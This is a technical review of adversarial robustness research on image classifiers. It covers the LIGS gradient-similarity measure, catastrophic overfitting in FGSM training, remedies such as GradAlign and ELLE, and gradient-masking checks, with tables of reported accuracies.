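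Fixup is a way of setting the initial weights so that deep residual networks can train without batch normalisation. Comparing the two methods is useful because switching between them hardly changes clean accuracy. Benz and colleagues found lower LIGS with batch normalisation than with Fixup in both a 20-layer and a 56-layer network. They don't report robust accuracy for these networks, but Galloway and colleagues compared the two methods in a wider 28-layer network on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 14.9% with batch normalisation and 20.3% with Fixup under L-infinity PGD, and 8.3% and 9.4% under L2 PGD. The method with higher LIGS also had higher robust accuracy, although the differences are much smaller than for the ResNet50 above.

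Training a network to have higher LIGS is a stronger test than watching the two measures change together. Benz and colleagues report that their LIGS penalty increased robust accuracy with little effect on clean accuracy, but they also show these results only in a plot. The penalty may change other properties of the network, such as the length of its gradients, so the gain doesn't prove that the cosine itself is responsible. The small effect on clean accuracy may not be typical. *SORA* notes that many methods for preventing catastrophic overfitting become robust by restricting the network's flexibility, for example through stronger regularisation, and that this harms clean accuracy.

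### Datasets with separated features

The closest thing to an independent check uses training sets that contain mainly one kind of feature. Benz and colleagues built three such sets for ten-class classification, using a method from Ilyas and colleagues:

- **Mainly robust features.** Start from an image of a different class and change its pixels until an adversarially trained network responds to it as it does to the target image. The match is in the network's penultimate layer, and the procedure takes 1,000 steps with no limit on the size of the change.
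- **Both kinds.** Use the same procedure with a normally trained network.
- **Only non-robust features.** Add a small adversarial perturbation that pushes an image towards a random class, and label the image with that class. A picture of a dog might carry the label "cat", so only the perturbation gives any useful information about the label.

A ResNet18 trained normally on the first set had a LIGS above 0.9 and relatively high robust accuracy. LIGS eventually became very low on the third set and was in between on the mixed set. The framework predicts this order, and the experimenters chose the kind of feature in each set without using LIGS.

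The third set also shows how LIGS changes as a network begins to learn. Benz and colleagues found that a network without batch normalisation never exceeded 10% accuracy on this set, which is random guessing. With batch normalisation, accuracy stayed at 10% for about 25 epochs while LIGS rose. When the network began to learn, LIGS quickly fell. The same happened with different random seeds.

These results support LIGS, but the sets differ in more than the kind of feature. In the third set, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its label, so the network has to respond strongly to faint patterns. LIGS could be low because the scores became steep, which would also happen if the patterns were hard to learn.

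Benz and colleagues used a fourth dataset to test the order of learning without relying on LIGS. They gave each image robust features of one class and non-robust features of another, so the network's predictions showed which kind it was using. With batch normalisation, agreement with the robust features climbed to about 80% in the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while agreement with the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. Without batch normalisation, the network relied on the robust features throughout. This is good evidence for the claim about the order of learning and makes that explanation for the fall in LIGS more plausible.

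### Is LIGS independent of accuracy?

Benz and colleagues call feature robustness "orthogonal" to usefulness because local linearity doesn't indicate whether a feature correlates with the true label. A high LIGS doesn't imply high accuracy, since networks with random weights can have a high LIGS without being accurate. This is a weaker claim than independence, which would also require accuracy to have no effect on LIGS.

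Accuracy can affect LIGS directly, because the loss uses the true label. In the three-class example from the section on computing LIGS, the classifier predicts A at both the image and its neighbour. If the correct label is A, the two input gradients have a cosine of 0.6. If the correct label is B, the gradients are (−0.7, 0.1) and (−0.9, 0.3), and their cosine is 0.98. The score here is higher when the prediction is wrong, even though the classifier and both inputs are the same.

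For a misclassified image, the correct class has a large negative weight in the gradient, which helps keep the gradient's direction steady. For a correctly classified image, the direction can change as the softmax shifts weight between wrong classes. A network may therefore have a higher LIGS partly because it makes more mistakes. Some of the fall in LIGS during normal training could come from rising accuracy, even if the kinds of features stayed the same.

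The experiments with other training choices give mixed evidence on whether LIGS is independent of clean accuracy. Benz and colleagues varied the network's width and depth, activation function, weight decay, learning rate and optimiser. Most of these had little effect on LIGS, and changing the optimiser affected clean accuracy more than LIGS, which is consistent with independence. But a higher initial learning rate raised LIGS early in training and lowered it later, while clean accuracy did the reverse. High weight decay also moved the two in opposite directions, although it had only a slight effect on LIGS at the end of training.

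The framework also contains a circularity. It defines a network as robust to degree β if its LIGS is at least β, so LIGS measures robustness in this sense by definition. The original definition requires a feature to remain useful under attack, and a steep linear classifier can meet the LIGS definition without meeting this one. Robust accuracy can't serve as an independent check because, according to the framework, it mixes robustness with usefulness. Without an independent measure of feature robustness, the claim that batch normalisation makes features less robust is partly a restatement of the finding that it lowers LIGS.

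A better test would compare networks with nearly equal clean accuracy, such as the unnormalised and group-normalised ResNet50s, on images that both classify correctly. Using the gradient of the difference between two fixed scores would also remove the effect of the label on the weights. If LIGS still differed between the networks, accuracy would be a much less likely explanation.

### Two robust networks with very different cosines

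*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, by Dhairysheel Durgule, gives a direct counterexample to the idea that higher gradient similarity means higher robust accuracy. Durgule trained three versions of a small network, with two convolutional layers and one output layer, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of clothing. Training for the first version used only clean images. Training for the other two also used images altered by 20-step PGD attacks, with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 for one version and 0.2 for the other, and weighted the losses on clean and attacked images equally.

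The robust accuracies in the table come from 20 steps of PGD with three random starts, on all 10,000 test images. The cosines between successive PGD steps come from an attack of size 0.1.

| Training | First-step cosine | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | plotted only | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD at 0.1 | 0.758 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
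| PGD at 0.2 | 0.198 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The network trained at 0.2 has a much lower first-step cosine than the one trained at 0.1, yet it is slightly more robust at 0.1 and 60 points more robust at 0.2. Ranking the two adversarially trained networks by first-step cosine would therefore put them in the wrong order. Greater usefulness in the sense of Benz and colleagues can't explain the advantage of the network trained at 0.2, because its clean accuracy is slightly lower. Its similarity is low only at the start of the attack and gradually rises at later steps, while similarity stays high throughout for the network trained at 0.1.

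The comparison at attack size 0.1 is fairer than the one at 0.2 because the cosines come from an attack of size 0.1. At that size, the cosines differ greatly but robust accuracy differs by only 2.3 points, so the cosine seems largely unrelated to robust accuracy rather than inversely related to it. The paper emphasises the 60-point gap at 0.2, but its cosines don't describe the loss that far from the image.

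The same mismatch weakens another of the paper's arguments. Durgule concludes that the loss fails to distinguish networks of very different robustness, because the two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses (0.388 and 0.440) at the end of the attack of size 0.1. But their robust accuracies at that attack size are also nearly the same, so one would expect similar losses.

Durgule prefers to record the step at which each image is first misclassified, and finds that this separates the three networks more clearly. The normal network usually fails at the first step, while the network trained at 0.2 still classifies most images correctly after the whole attack. But the accuracies in the table imply that an attack of size 0.1 leaves the network trained at 0.1 with about 85% of its correct classifications, compared with 89% for the network trained at 0.2. The failure step adds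 information about when an attack succeeds, but the final difference between these two networks is small.

The cosines here are measured along the attack, so they are not LIGS values. The attack starts at a random point in the box, not at the original image, and takes steps of 0.025 per pixel in the direction that raises the loss. The first step can have an L2 length of up to 0.7, but the default LIGS noise would have a length of about 0.28 on an image of this size. Both networks could therefore have a high LIGS and still have different cosines along the attack.

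The study also covers only one small network and one simple dataset, and it did not use AutoAttack. A low cosine between steps can mean that PGD is not reliably finding a good direction. In that case, 68.2% would overestimate the robustness of the network trained at 0.2. A stronger attack could change the result, but it would have to remove most of the 60-point gap to reverse the ranking at that size.

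### Local gradient consistency in ImageNet networks

*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) reports a larger set of measurements, covering 12 ImageNet networks with 200 images each. Its local gradient consistency measure has the same formula as LIGS, but it creates five neighbours per image using uniform noise between −1/255 and 1/255. On a 224 by 224 colour image, this noise has an L2 length of about 0.9, less than a quarter that of the default LIGS noise.

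| Network | Training | Local gradient consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Normal | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | Normal | 0.64 |
| CLIP | Matching images with text | 0.72 |
| DenseNet121 | Normal | 0.74 |
| InceptionV3 | Normal | 0.81 |
| ResNet18 | Normal | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | Normal | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Normal | 0.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | Normal | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, two models | Adversarial | 0.98 and 0.98 |
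| ViT-B | Adversarial | 1.00 |

The three adversarially trained networks have higher gradient similarity than the other nine. Measuring it takes little data. For one of the robust networks, the average was 0.9815 over 50 images and 0.9812 over 1,000. Results vary more for normally trained networks, and Jiang and Chen report changes of about 0.02 between runs with different images and noise.

The normally trained networks differ much more, with values from 0.36 to 0.90, but it isn't clear that these differences reflect robustness. Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are at opposite ends of the range, though both are transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. Jiang and Chen suggest that the way Swin-B divides its patches into shifting windows makes its gradient change abruptly, but they don't test this.

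Comparing these scores with the earlier robust accuracies gives a rough check. Benz and colleagues tested three of the same architectures on ImageNet with an L2 limit of 0.25. The ResNet50 with batch normalisation kept 19.5% accuracy and the ResNet18 kept 16.8%, while the VGG16 kept 15.6% without batch normalisation and 6.0% with it. The ResNet50 was the most robust of the three but has by far the lowest gradient consistency.

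The result is the opposite on CIFAR-10. Jiang and Chen measured a gradient similarity of 0.94 for a VGG16 and 0.90 for a ResNet50, and the VGG16 was also more robust in experiments by Benz and colleagues. The two papers used different trained copies of these networks and different noise, so neither comparison is strong evidence. Together, the two comparisons give no reason to expect a consistent ranking.

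### Saturation and a robust network with a low score

Jiang and Chen also measured gradient consistency in a series of ResNet-50 networks that differ mainly in the size of the attack used in adversarial training, which makes it easier to see how consistency depends on training strength. They used only images that each network classified correctly.

| Training attack size | Local gradient consistency |
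|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| 0.5/255 | 0.99 |
| 1/255 | 0.99 |
| 2/255 | 0.99 |
| 4/255 | 0.98 |
| 8/255 | 0.80 |

Adversarial training with the weakest attack, 0.5/255, raises the score to 0.99. Increasing the attack to 4/255 doesn't raise it further. At 8/255 the score drops to 0.80, below those of several normally trained networks in the previous table, including the ResNet18 and the VGG16.

The low score doesn't seem to result from averaging cosines. Jiang and Chen also computed a consistency measure from pairs of noisy neighbours, in which images with longer gradients count for more. On this measure, the network scored 0.28, while the other adversarially trained networks all scored 0.97 or higher.

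The ResNet-50 adversarially trained at a perturbation size of 8/255 may have a low consistency score because the network is too small for that training. Its clean accuracy was only 54.5%, compared with 76.1% for the normally trained version, and a ViT-B adversarially trained at the same perturbation size had a consistency of 1.00. The ViT-B also had a different training procedure, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of network size. Whatever the cause, a low score doesn't prove that a network had no adversarial training.

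On CIFAR-10, Jiang and Chen used nine adversarially trained networks whose published AutoAttack accuracies range from 49.3% to 71.1%. All nine have high gradient consistency, so the score changes little across a range of almost 22 points in robust accuracy. The paper gives exact scores for only two of them, 0.995 for a network with 49.3% robust accuracy and 0.997 for one with 53.4%. The more robust network scored higher, but the difference is far smaller than the usual variation between measurements of normally trained networks. For example, a normally trained ResNet18 scored 0.85 in one part of the paper and 0.92 in another.

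The threshold between the two groups also changes with the dataset. A threshold of 0.92 separates the 12 ImageNet networks perfectly. On CIFAR-10, two of the four normally trained networks score above it, at 0.923 and 0.937, although the two adversarially trained networks with published values score higher still. Anyone using gradient consistency to identify robust training would have to set a new threshold for each dataset and noise level.

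The scores saturate partly because the noise is small. By the small-step formula in the section on computing LIGS, noise four times as large would make the shortfall from 1 about 16 times larger. Scores of 0.995 and 0.997 would become roughly 0.92 and 0.95, which are easier to tell apart. The actual change is probably smaller in ReLU networks, and a wider range of scores wouldn't necessarily track robust accuracy any better. The nine CIFAR-10 networks would be good for testing this because their AutoAttack accuracies are already available and cover a wide range.

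### Curvature and robustness across many networks

Two other recent studies compare robustness with curvature instead of gradient similarity. Both make a simple relationship between smoothness and robustness less likely.

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) replaced ReLU, the activation function that each unit applies to its input, with smooth functions. They controlled how sharply these functions bend, as measured by their largest second derivative. For each of three families of functions, they tried 50 settings and adversarially trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 per setting.

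AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 rose as the largest second derivative increased to about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then declined. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network, on CIFAR-100, and with two other adversarial training methods. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be noise, but the overall pattern appeared in every comparison.

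They explain that activation functions that bend too little limit what the network can learn, while those that bend too sharply make the loss more curved with respect to the weights. This explanation is not about the similarity of input gradients, but a network with gently bending activations is closer to linear, which tends to make its input gradients more similar. If so, increasing gradient similarity in this way would improve robust accuracy only up to a point. Beyond that point, in Benz and colleagues' terms, the network would lose more usefulness than it gained in robustness.

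*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) estimates the curvature of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. Classifiers built to withstand common image corruptions had slightly flatter boundaries than ordinary ones, but a classifier's boundary curvature was not strongly related to its robustness. The paper suggests that common corruptions are usually larger than adversarial perturbations, so training against them may not flatten the boundary close to an image the way adversarial training does.

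## Using gradient similarity to detect attacks that fail

When a classifier withstands an attack, either the classifier is robust or the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Gradient similarity is better at distinguishing these cases than at ranking classifiers by robustness. A one-step attack works well only if the gradient at the image still points in a useful direction at the end of the step, and gradient similarity measures roughly this. The clearest example is catastrophic overfitting, in which the one-step attack used for training starts to fail partway through.

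### How FGSM training collapses

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against FGSM with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and tracked its performance on the test set. At first, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so a single-step attack was nearly as effective as a multi-step one. Around epoch 23, this stopped being true within a single epoch.

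| Measure on the test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time.

FGSM training lowers the loss at one point per image, the corner that the image's gradient points to in the box of allowed perturbations. A network can achieve this by keeping the loss low throughout the box, which makes it robust. It can also shape the loss so that the gradient points to a corner where the loss is low. The FGSM examples then become easy to classify, and training no longer tests the rest of the box.

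Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction climbs steeply for the first 2/255, then falls and is low again at 8/255. FGSM steps straight to 8/255 and misses the peak. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak, computes a new gradient there and continues in a better direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* plots the loss along the gradient for several networks and finds this sharp rise and rapid fall in those with misleading gradients.

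Wong and colleagues' earlier remedy was to start FGSM from a random point in the box. They suggested this helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner of the box, which removes the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not needed.

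They give a simpler explanation, that a random start shortens the perturbation, and the loss is closer to linear over a shorter step. With the recommended step of 10/255, clipping to the box leaves an average L2 length equal to that of a change of about 7/255 in every pixel. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start, both with early stopping. The random start only raised the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

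### A collapse caused by one filter

The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four small filters, using FGSM at 10/255, and the network collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies pixel noise. This filter and its outgoing weights grew much larger, unlike the other three filters.

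Gradient alignment after the collapse was 0.08. Setting the one filter to zero raised it to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

The reason is easiest to see in a network with one filter, which the image feeds in separate patches. The filter's ReLU unit is on for some patches and off for others. If all the outgoing weights have the same size, the cosine between the gradients at the image and its neighbour is

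(patches on at both) / √(patches on at the image × patches on at the neighbour)

For the Laplace filter, nearly all patches are off at the original image, but random noise switches on almost half of them. Suppose 4 patches out of 100 are on at the image and 50 at the neighbour. Even if the original 4 all stay on, the cosine is only 4/√200, or 0.28. If 2 of them switch off, it falls to 0.14.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. The small network shows one way alignment can disappear, but the mechanism in a ResNet-18 may be spread across more filters.

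### Why the gradients are aligned at the start

FGSM training usually works for several epochs before it fails. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the early success with a lemma about gradient alignment in an untrained one-layer convolutional network. It assumes patches with uniformly distributed pixel values between 0 and 1, Gaussian random weights and no biases. As the numbers of filters and patches grow,

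alignment ≥ max{0.5, 1 − √2 × √(average of exp(−a²/ε²))}

Here, a denotes a filter's response to a patch after the filter is rescaled to length 1. The floor of 0.5, explained in the section on computing LIGS, holds for noise of any size, but the other term is more useful when the noise is small.

Noise changes the gradient only where it pushes a filter's response past zero, switching a unit on or off. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent random terms, to show that noise of size ε switches a unit with response a with probability at most exp(−a²/2ε²). For ε = 8/255 and a response of 0.1, this is at most 0.6%. A typical response for a 3-by-3 colour patch is about 0.6, so noise of this size switches few units. By a rough calculation, the lower bound on alignment is about 0.7.

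The lemma doesn't cover deep networks, but the value of 0.85 measured in an untrained ResNet-18 fits the same pattern. When FGSM training starts, the gradients make a single step a good attack. This can change only if training moves the weights well away from their random initial values.

### GradAlign

GradAlign is meant to preserve the initial alignment. It adds λ(1 − cosine) to the loss on each FGSM example, using the same cosine as gradient alignment. Stronger attacks require a larger λ. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.03 at 1/255, 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255.

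All the training methods compared did about equally well at perturbation sizes up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, but differed at larger sizes. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five training runs without early stopping.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
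| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% | 47.0% | 31.3% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 38.3% |

Two-step PGD training can also collapse, though at larger perturbation sizes than FGSM training. GradAlign helps at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN, where two-step PGD otherwise collapses in some runs, but makes little difference at 8/255. This suggests that GradAlign prevents the collapse but adds little robustness of its own, which agrees with the earlier finding that GradAlign without FGSM training gave no significant gain.

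GradAlign also prevented the collapse at perturbation sizes of 24/255 and 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs at 8/255. The 32/255 result is only a check on the method, since accuracy without an attack was 23% at that size.

On ImageNet, FGSM training often did not collapse even without GradAlign. At 4/255, plain FGSM training kept 30.6% robust accuracy, compared with 30.5% when GradAlign was added. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after about three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. This reverses the usual order on CIFAR-10, but the experiment was not repeated over several random seeds.

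A penalty on gradients could produce misleading gradients, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran AutoAttack. At 8/255, it lowered GradAlign's robust accuracy by about three points to 44.5%, a typical drop for adversarially trained networks. At 16/255, it lowered accuracy from 28.9% to 20.6%. This larger drop doesn't seem specific to GradAlign, since ten-step PGD training scored 33.2% under PGD in their paper and 24.8% under AutoAttack in a later paper by Abad Rocamora and colleagues.

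GradAlign's main disadvantage is that it made FGSM training about three times slower, because updating the weights requires differentiating through a gradient. Without GradAlign, training takes one backward pass per attack step and one for the weights, so FGSM takes two passes, two-step PGD three and ten-step PGD eleven. Two-step PGD should therefore take about half as long as FGSM with GradAlign, and at 8/255 it gave slightly more robust models. GradAlign makes more sense for larger perturbations, where two-step PGD becomes unreliable.

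### ELLE and its reliability

ELLE (efficient local linearity enforcement), the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, penalises the square of the linearity error described in the section on computing LIGS, so it does not need to differentiate through a gradient. If the random point is a fraction α of the way along the line between the two noisy copies, the error for a smooth network is approximately α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative of the loss along that line. ELLE therefore penalises curvature in random directions using three loss values.

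The paper also tests an adaptive version, ELLE-A, which uses a sudden loss of linearity during training as a warning sign. The penalty starts at zero. When the linearity error exceeds its past average by more than two standard deviations, ELLE-A raises the penalty to its maximum and then lets it decay.

| Training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CURE with FGSM | 43.6% | 18.3% |
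| GradAlign | 44.7% | 17.5% |
| ELLE | 42.8% | 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 44.3% | 18.0% |
| Ten-step PGD | 47.0% | 24.8% |

The two versions of ELLE took less than half as long to train as the earlier linearity penalties and reached similar robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. All the methods with linearity penalties had much lower robust accuracy than ten-step PGD at 16/255.

ELLE looks less dependable in later results. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, lists AutoAttack results from a benchmark that trains every method for 100 epochs at 8/255. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so even plain FGSM scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10 instead of 0%.

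| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% | 25.00% | 18.15% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

ELLE's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 is 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give that spread, so at least one run probably collapsed. ELLE's penalty takes less compute than GradAlign's, but it measures linearity only along a random line, while GradAlign compares whole gradients. This may explain why their results differ. The strength of ELLE's penalty may also not have suited the longer training.

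Abad Rocamora and colleagues themselves warn about what they call delayed catastrophic overfitting, where a method can avoid the collapse at one attack size or training length but still suffer from it at a larger size or over a longer run. A claim that a method prevents the collapse therefore applies only to the sizes and lengths tested.

### Preventing the collapse without a similarity penalty

Several methods in the table do about as well as GradAlign, or better, without comparing gradients. N-FGSM adds more noise than the usual random start and, as *SORA* explains, doesn't clip the result back into the box. ZeroGrad leaves pixels with very small gradient entries unchanged. FGSM moves these pixels as far as any others, even though their gradient entries are the most likely to change sign when the image changes slightly.

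*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the shape of the step by measuring its size with an Lp norm, so pixels with larger gradient entries change more. The paper links the collapse to gradients concentrated in few pixels, because a measure of this concentration changes sharply when the collapse begins. The method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and took 1.42 times as long as FGSM training.

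That experiment also used a noisy starting point, so the paper includes a control with the same setup but an ordinary FGSM step. One of the control's three runs collapsed. This suggests that the shape of the step matters as well as the noise, although three runs are too few to show how often the collapse occurs.

*Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) penalises training examples whose loss falls when the attack is meant to raise it, which is direct evidence that the attack step failed. In 200-epoch runs at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start ended at 0% robust accuracy, and the penalty raised this to 36.1%. The penalty made almost no difference when added to N-FGSM, which hadn't collapsed (37.4% compared with 37.0%).

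### Does lost linearity cause the collapse?

Since PGD can't beat FGSM when the loss is linear, a network with 87% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD must have a nonlinear loss somewhere in the box. But networks can also lose linearity without collapsing, and something else may start that change.

*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) supports this distinction with experiments on a simple network. It concludes that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary.

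Pan gives a more detailed timeline than Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Plain FGSM training collapsed at epochs 19 to 21 in three runs. Pan saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, while accuracy without an attack rose from 73% to 80%. In checks every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, before robustness fell.

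We would expect that order if lost alignment caused the collapse, but it doesn't prove causation, because changes in the weights could cause both. To study the weights, Pan also saved a running average of them, updated by 0.05% at each training step. The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD and a cosine of at least 0.75 throughout the collapse.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, this removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. Minimizing the loss therefore does little to reverse the drift. Pan's remedy restores the averaged weights whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best. A base method collapsed in two of four runs without this safeguard and in none of four runs with it. Zero collapses in four runs is still consistent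 with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. They propose that a collapsed network uses a separate pathway to recognise class-specific patterns in the FGSM perturbations. These patterns reveal the correct class, so the network classifies attacked images well without becoming robust.

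As evidence, they compared the distributions of FGSM directions for different classes. The distributions were distinct at epoch 5 but overlapped at epoch 20, after the collapse. They attribute this to the second pathway dominating the gradient. Further training on clean images fixed the problem only temporarily. Penalising weights far from their layer's average prevented the collapse without comparing any gradients.

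This remedy fits the four-filter network, in which one filter grew much larger than the rest. A pathway that responds strongly to faint patterns would also make the gradient change quickly near an image, so the accounts by Pan and by Zhao and colleagues could both describe how linearity disappears. Neither account shows that losing linearity is harmless. The evidence best supports the view that this loss is a necessary part of the failure, but its original cause is still uncertain.

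### Checking for gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is one form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples that still exist. Some defences cause it by design, and some networks learn it during training. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* lists four warning signs:

- Attacks that use no gradients do better than attacks that do.
- An attack with no size limit fails to fool the network on every image.
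- Allowing larger perturbations doesn't lower accuracy.
- Accuracy under a one-step attack is much higher than under a longer attack.

The second sign works because an attack with no limit on perturbation size can turn any image plain grey. If PGD can't reduce accuracy to zero under those conditions, the attack isn't working properly.

These checks can require a lot of computation, and they usually give a yes-or-no answer. The paper therefore tests several graded measures, including the cosine between the perturbations from FGSM and from ten-step PGD. It applies them to CIFAR-10 networks with various defences and compares the results with those from AutoAttack. The table shows selected results for a perturbation limit of 8/255.

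| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| FGSM training, no collapse | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% | 0.70 |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| PGD training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
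| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |

All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test on about 200 images. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gaps between attacks are much larger. Across the networks, a lower cosine was associated with a larger gap between FGSM and AutoAttack accuracy. A second measure, the average cosine between the perturbations at successive PGD steps, gave similar results.

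The most useful cases are two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. Their accuracy hardly falls between FGSM and PGD, so comparing those two attacks would raise little suspicion. Their gradient cosines of 0.45 and 0.48 are suspicious, however, because the other published defences in the paper score between 0.65 and 0.77. AutoAttack confirms the problem by lowering the accuracy of each defence by about another 30 points.

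The cosine has two weaknesses as a test. It uses PGD as the standard of comparison, so if PGD fails in the same way as FGSM, the two perturbations can be similar even though both are poor. The paper also notes that scores depend on the architecture, so an evaluator needs a reference score from a robust network of the same design.

### A reversal caused by batch normalisation

A network can also appear robust to FGSM without any defence. In experiments by Benz and colleagues, batch normalisation made normally trained networks more robust to FGSM but less robust to PGD. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, first without batch normalisation and then with it.

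| Network | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, L-infinity 1/255 | PGD, L2 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 32.51% → 40.86% | 70.47% → 63.87% | 51.30% → 39.31% |
| VGG16 | 23.26% → 51.28% | 63.18% → 56.05% | 34.01% → 28.61% |
| ResNet50 | 28.23% → 38.07% | 49.33% → 36.37% | 29.24% → 9.15% |

Under FGSM, batch normalisation seems to more than double the robustness of the VGG16, but both PGD columns show the opposite ranking. Benz and colleagues explain the reversal by local linearity. Batch normalisation lowers LIGS, so the gradient at the image predicts the loss one step away less accurately, and FGSM chooses a less effective perturbation.

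The FGSM attack was four times as large as the L-infinity PGD attack, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The VGG16 with batch normalisation kept 56.05% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, so its 51.28% under FGSM at 4/255 is possible on these figures alone. Running PGD at 4/255 on both networks would settle the matter.

At 4/255, the normally trained ResNet-18 in the CURE experiments kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD. If the VGG16 networks behave similarly, both have almost no robustness at 4/255, and the 28-point gain only measures how much more often FGSM fails.

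Longer normal training can also make a network look robust when it isn't. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs had 3% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, and one trained for 100 epochs had 43%. Both had 0% under PGD. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations was 0.29 for the first network and 0.06 for the second, and the lower value correctly indicated that the second network's higher FGSM accuracy was less trustworthy.

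### Interpreting a drop, a low value and a high value

A sudden drop in gradient similarity during adversarial training is the most informative result, because the architecture, data and noise size stay the same while the weights change. It is strong evidence that the training attack has begun to fail. A gradual decline is less worrying. In ImageNet training at 2/255 and 4/255, gradient alignment fell slowly over many epochs without a collapse, much as it does in PGD training.

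Measuring once per epoch may not be often enough for the drop to serve as a warning. The decline Pan observed lasted only 200 to 300 batches, and statistical warning signs computed from once-per-epoch curves appeared in 3 of 11 collapses. After a drop, the evaluator should run PGD with many steps. During one of Pan's collapses, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

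A steady low value is harder to interpret. The undefended ResNet-18 and the collapsed network have nearly the same FGSM–PGD cosine, 0.06 and 0.07, so the score can't distinguish a failed defence from the absence of one. A low value also doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable, since the Fashion-MNIST network trained at 0.2 in the previous section was fairly robust to PGD despite its low first-step cosine. It is a reason to disregard one-step results and run AutoAttack, including its gradient-free part.

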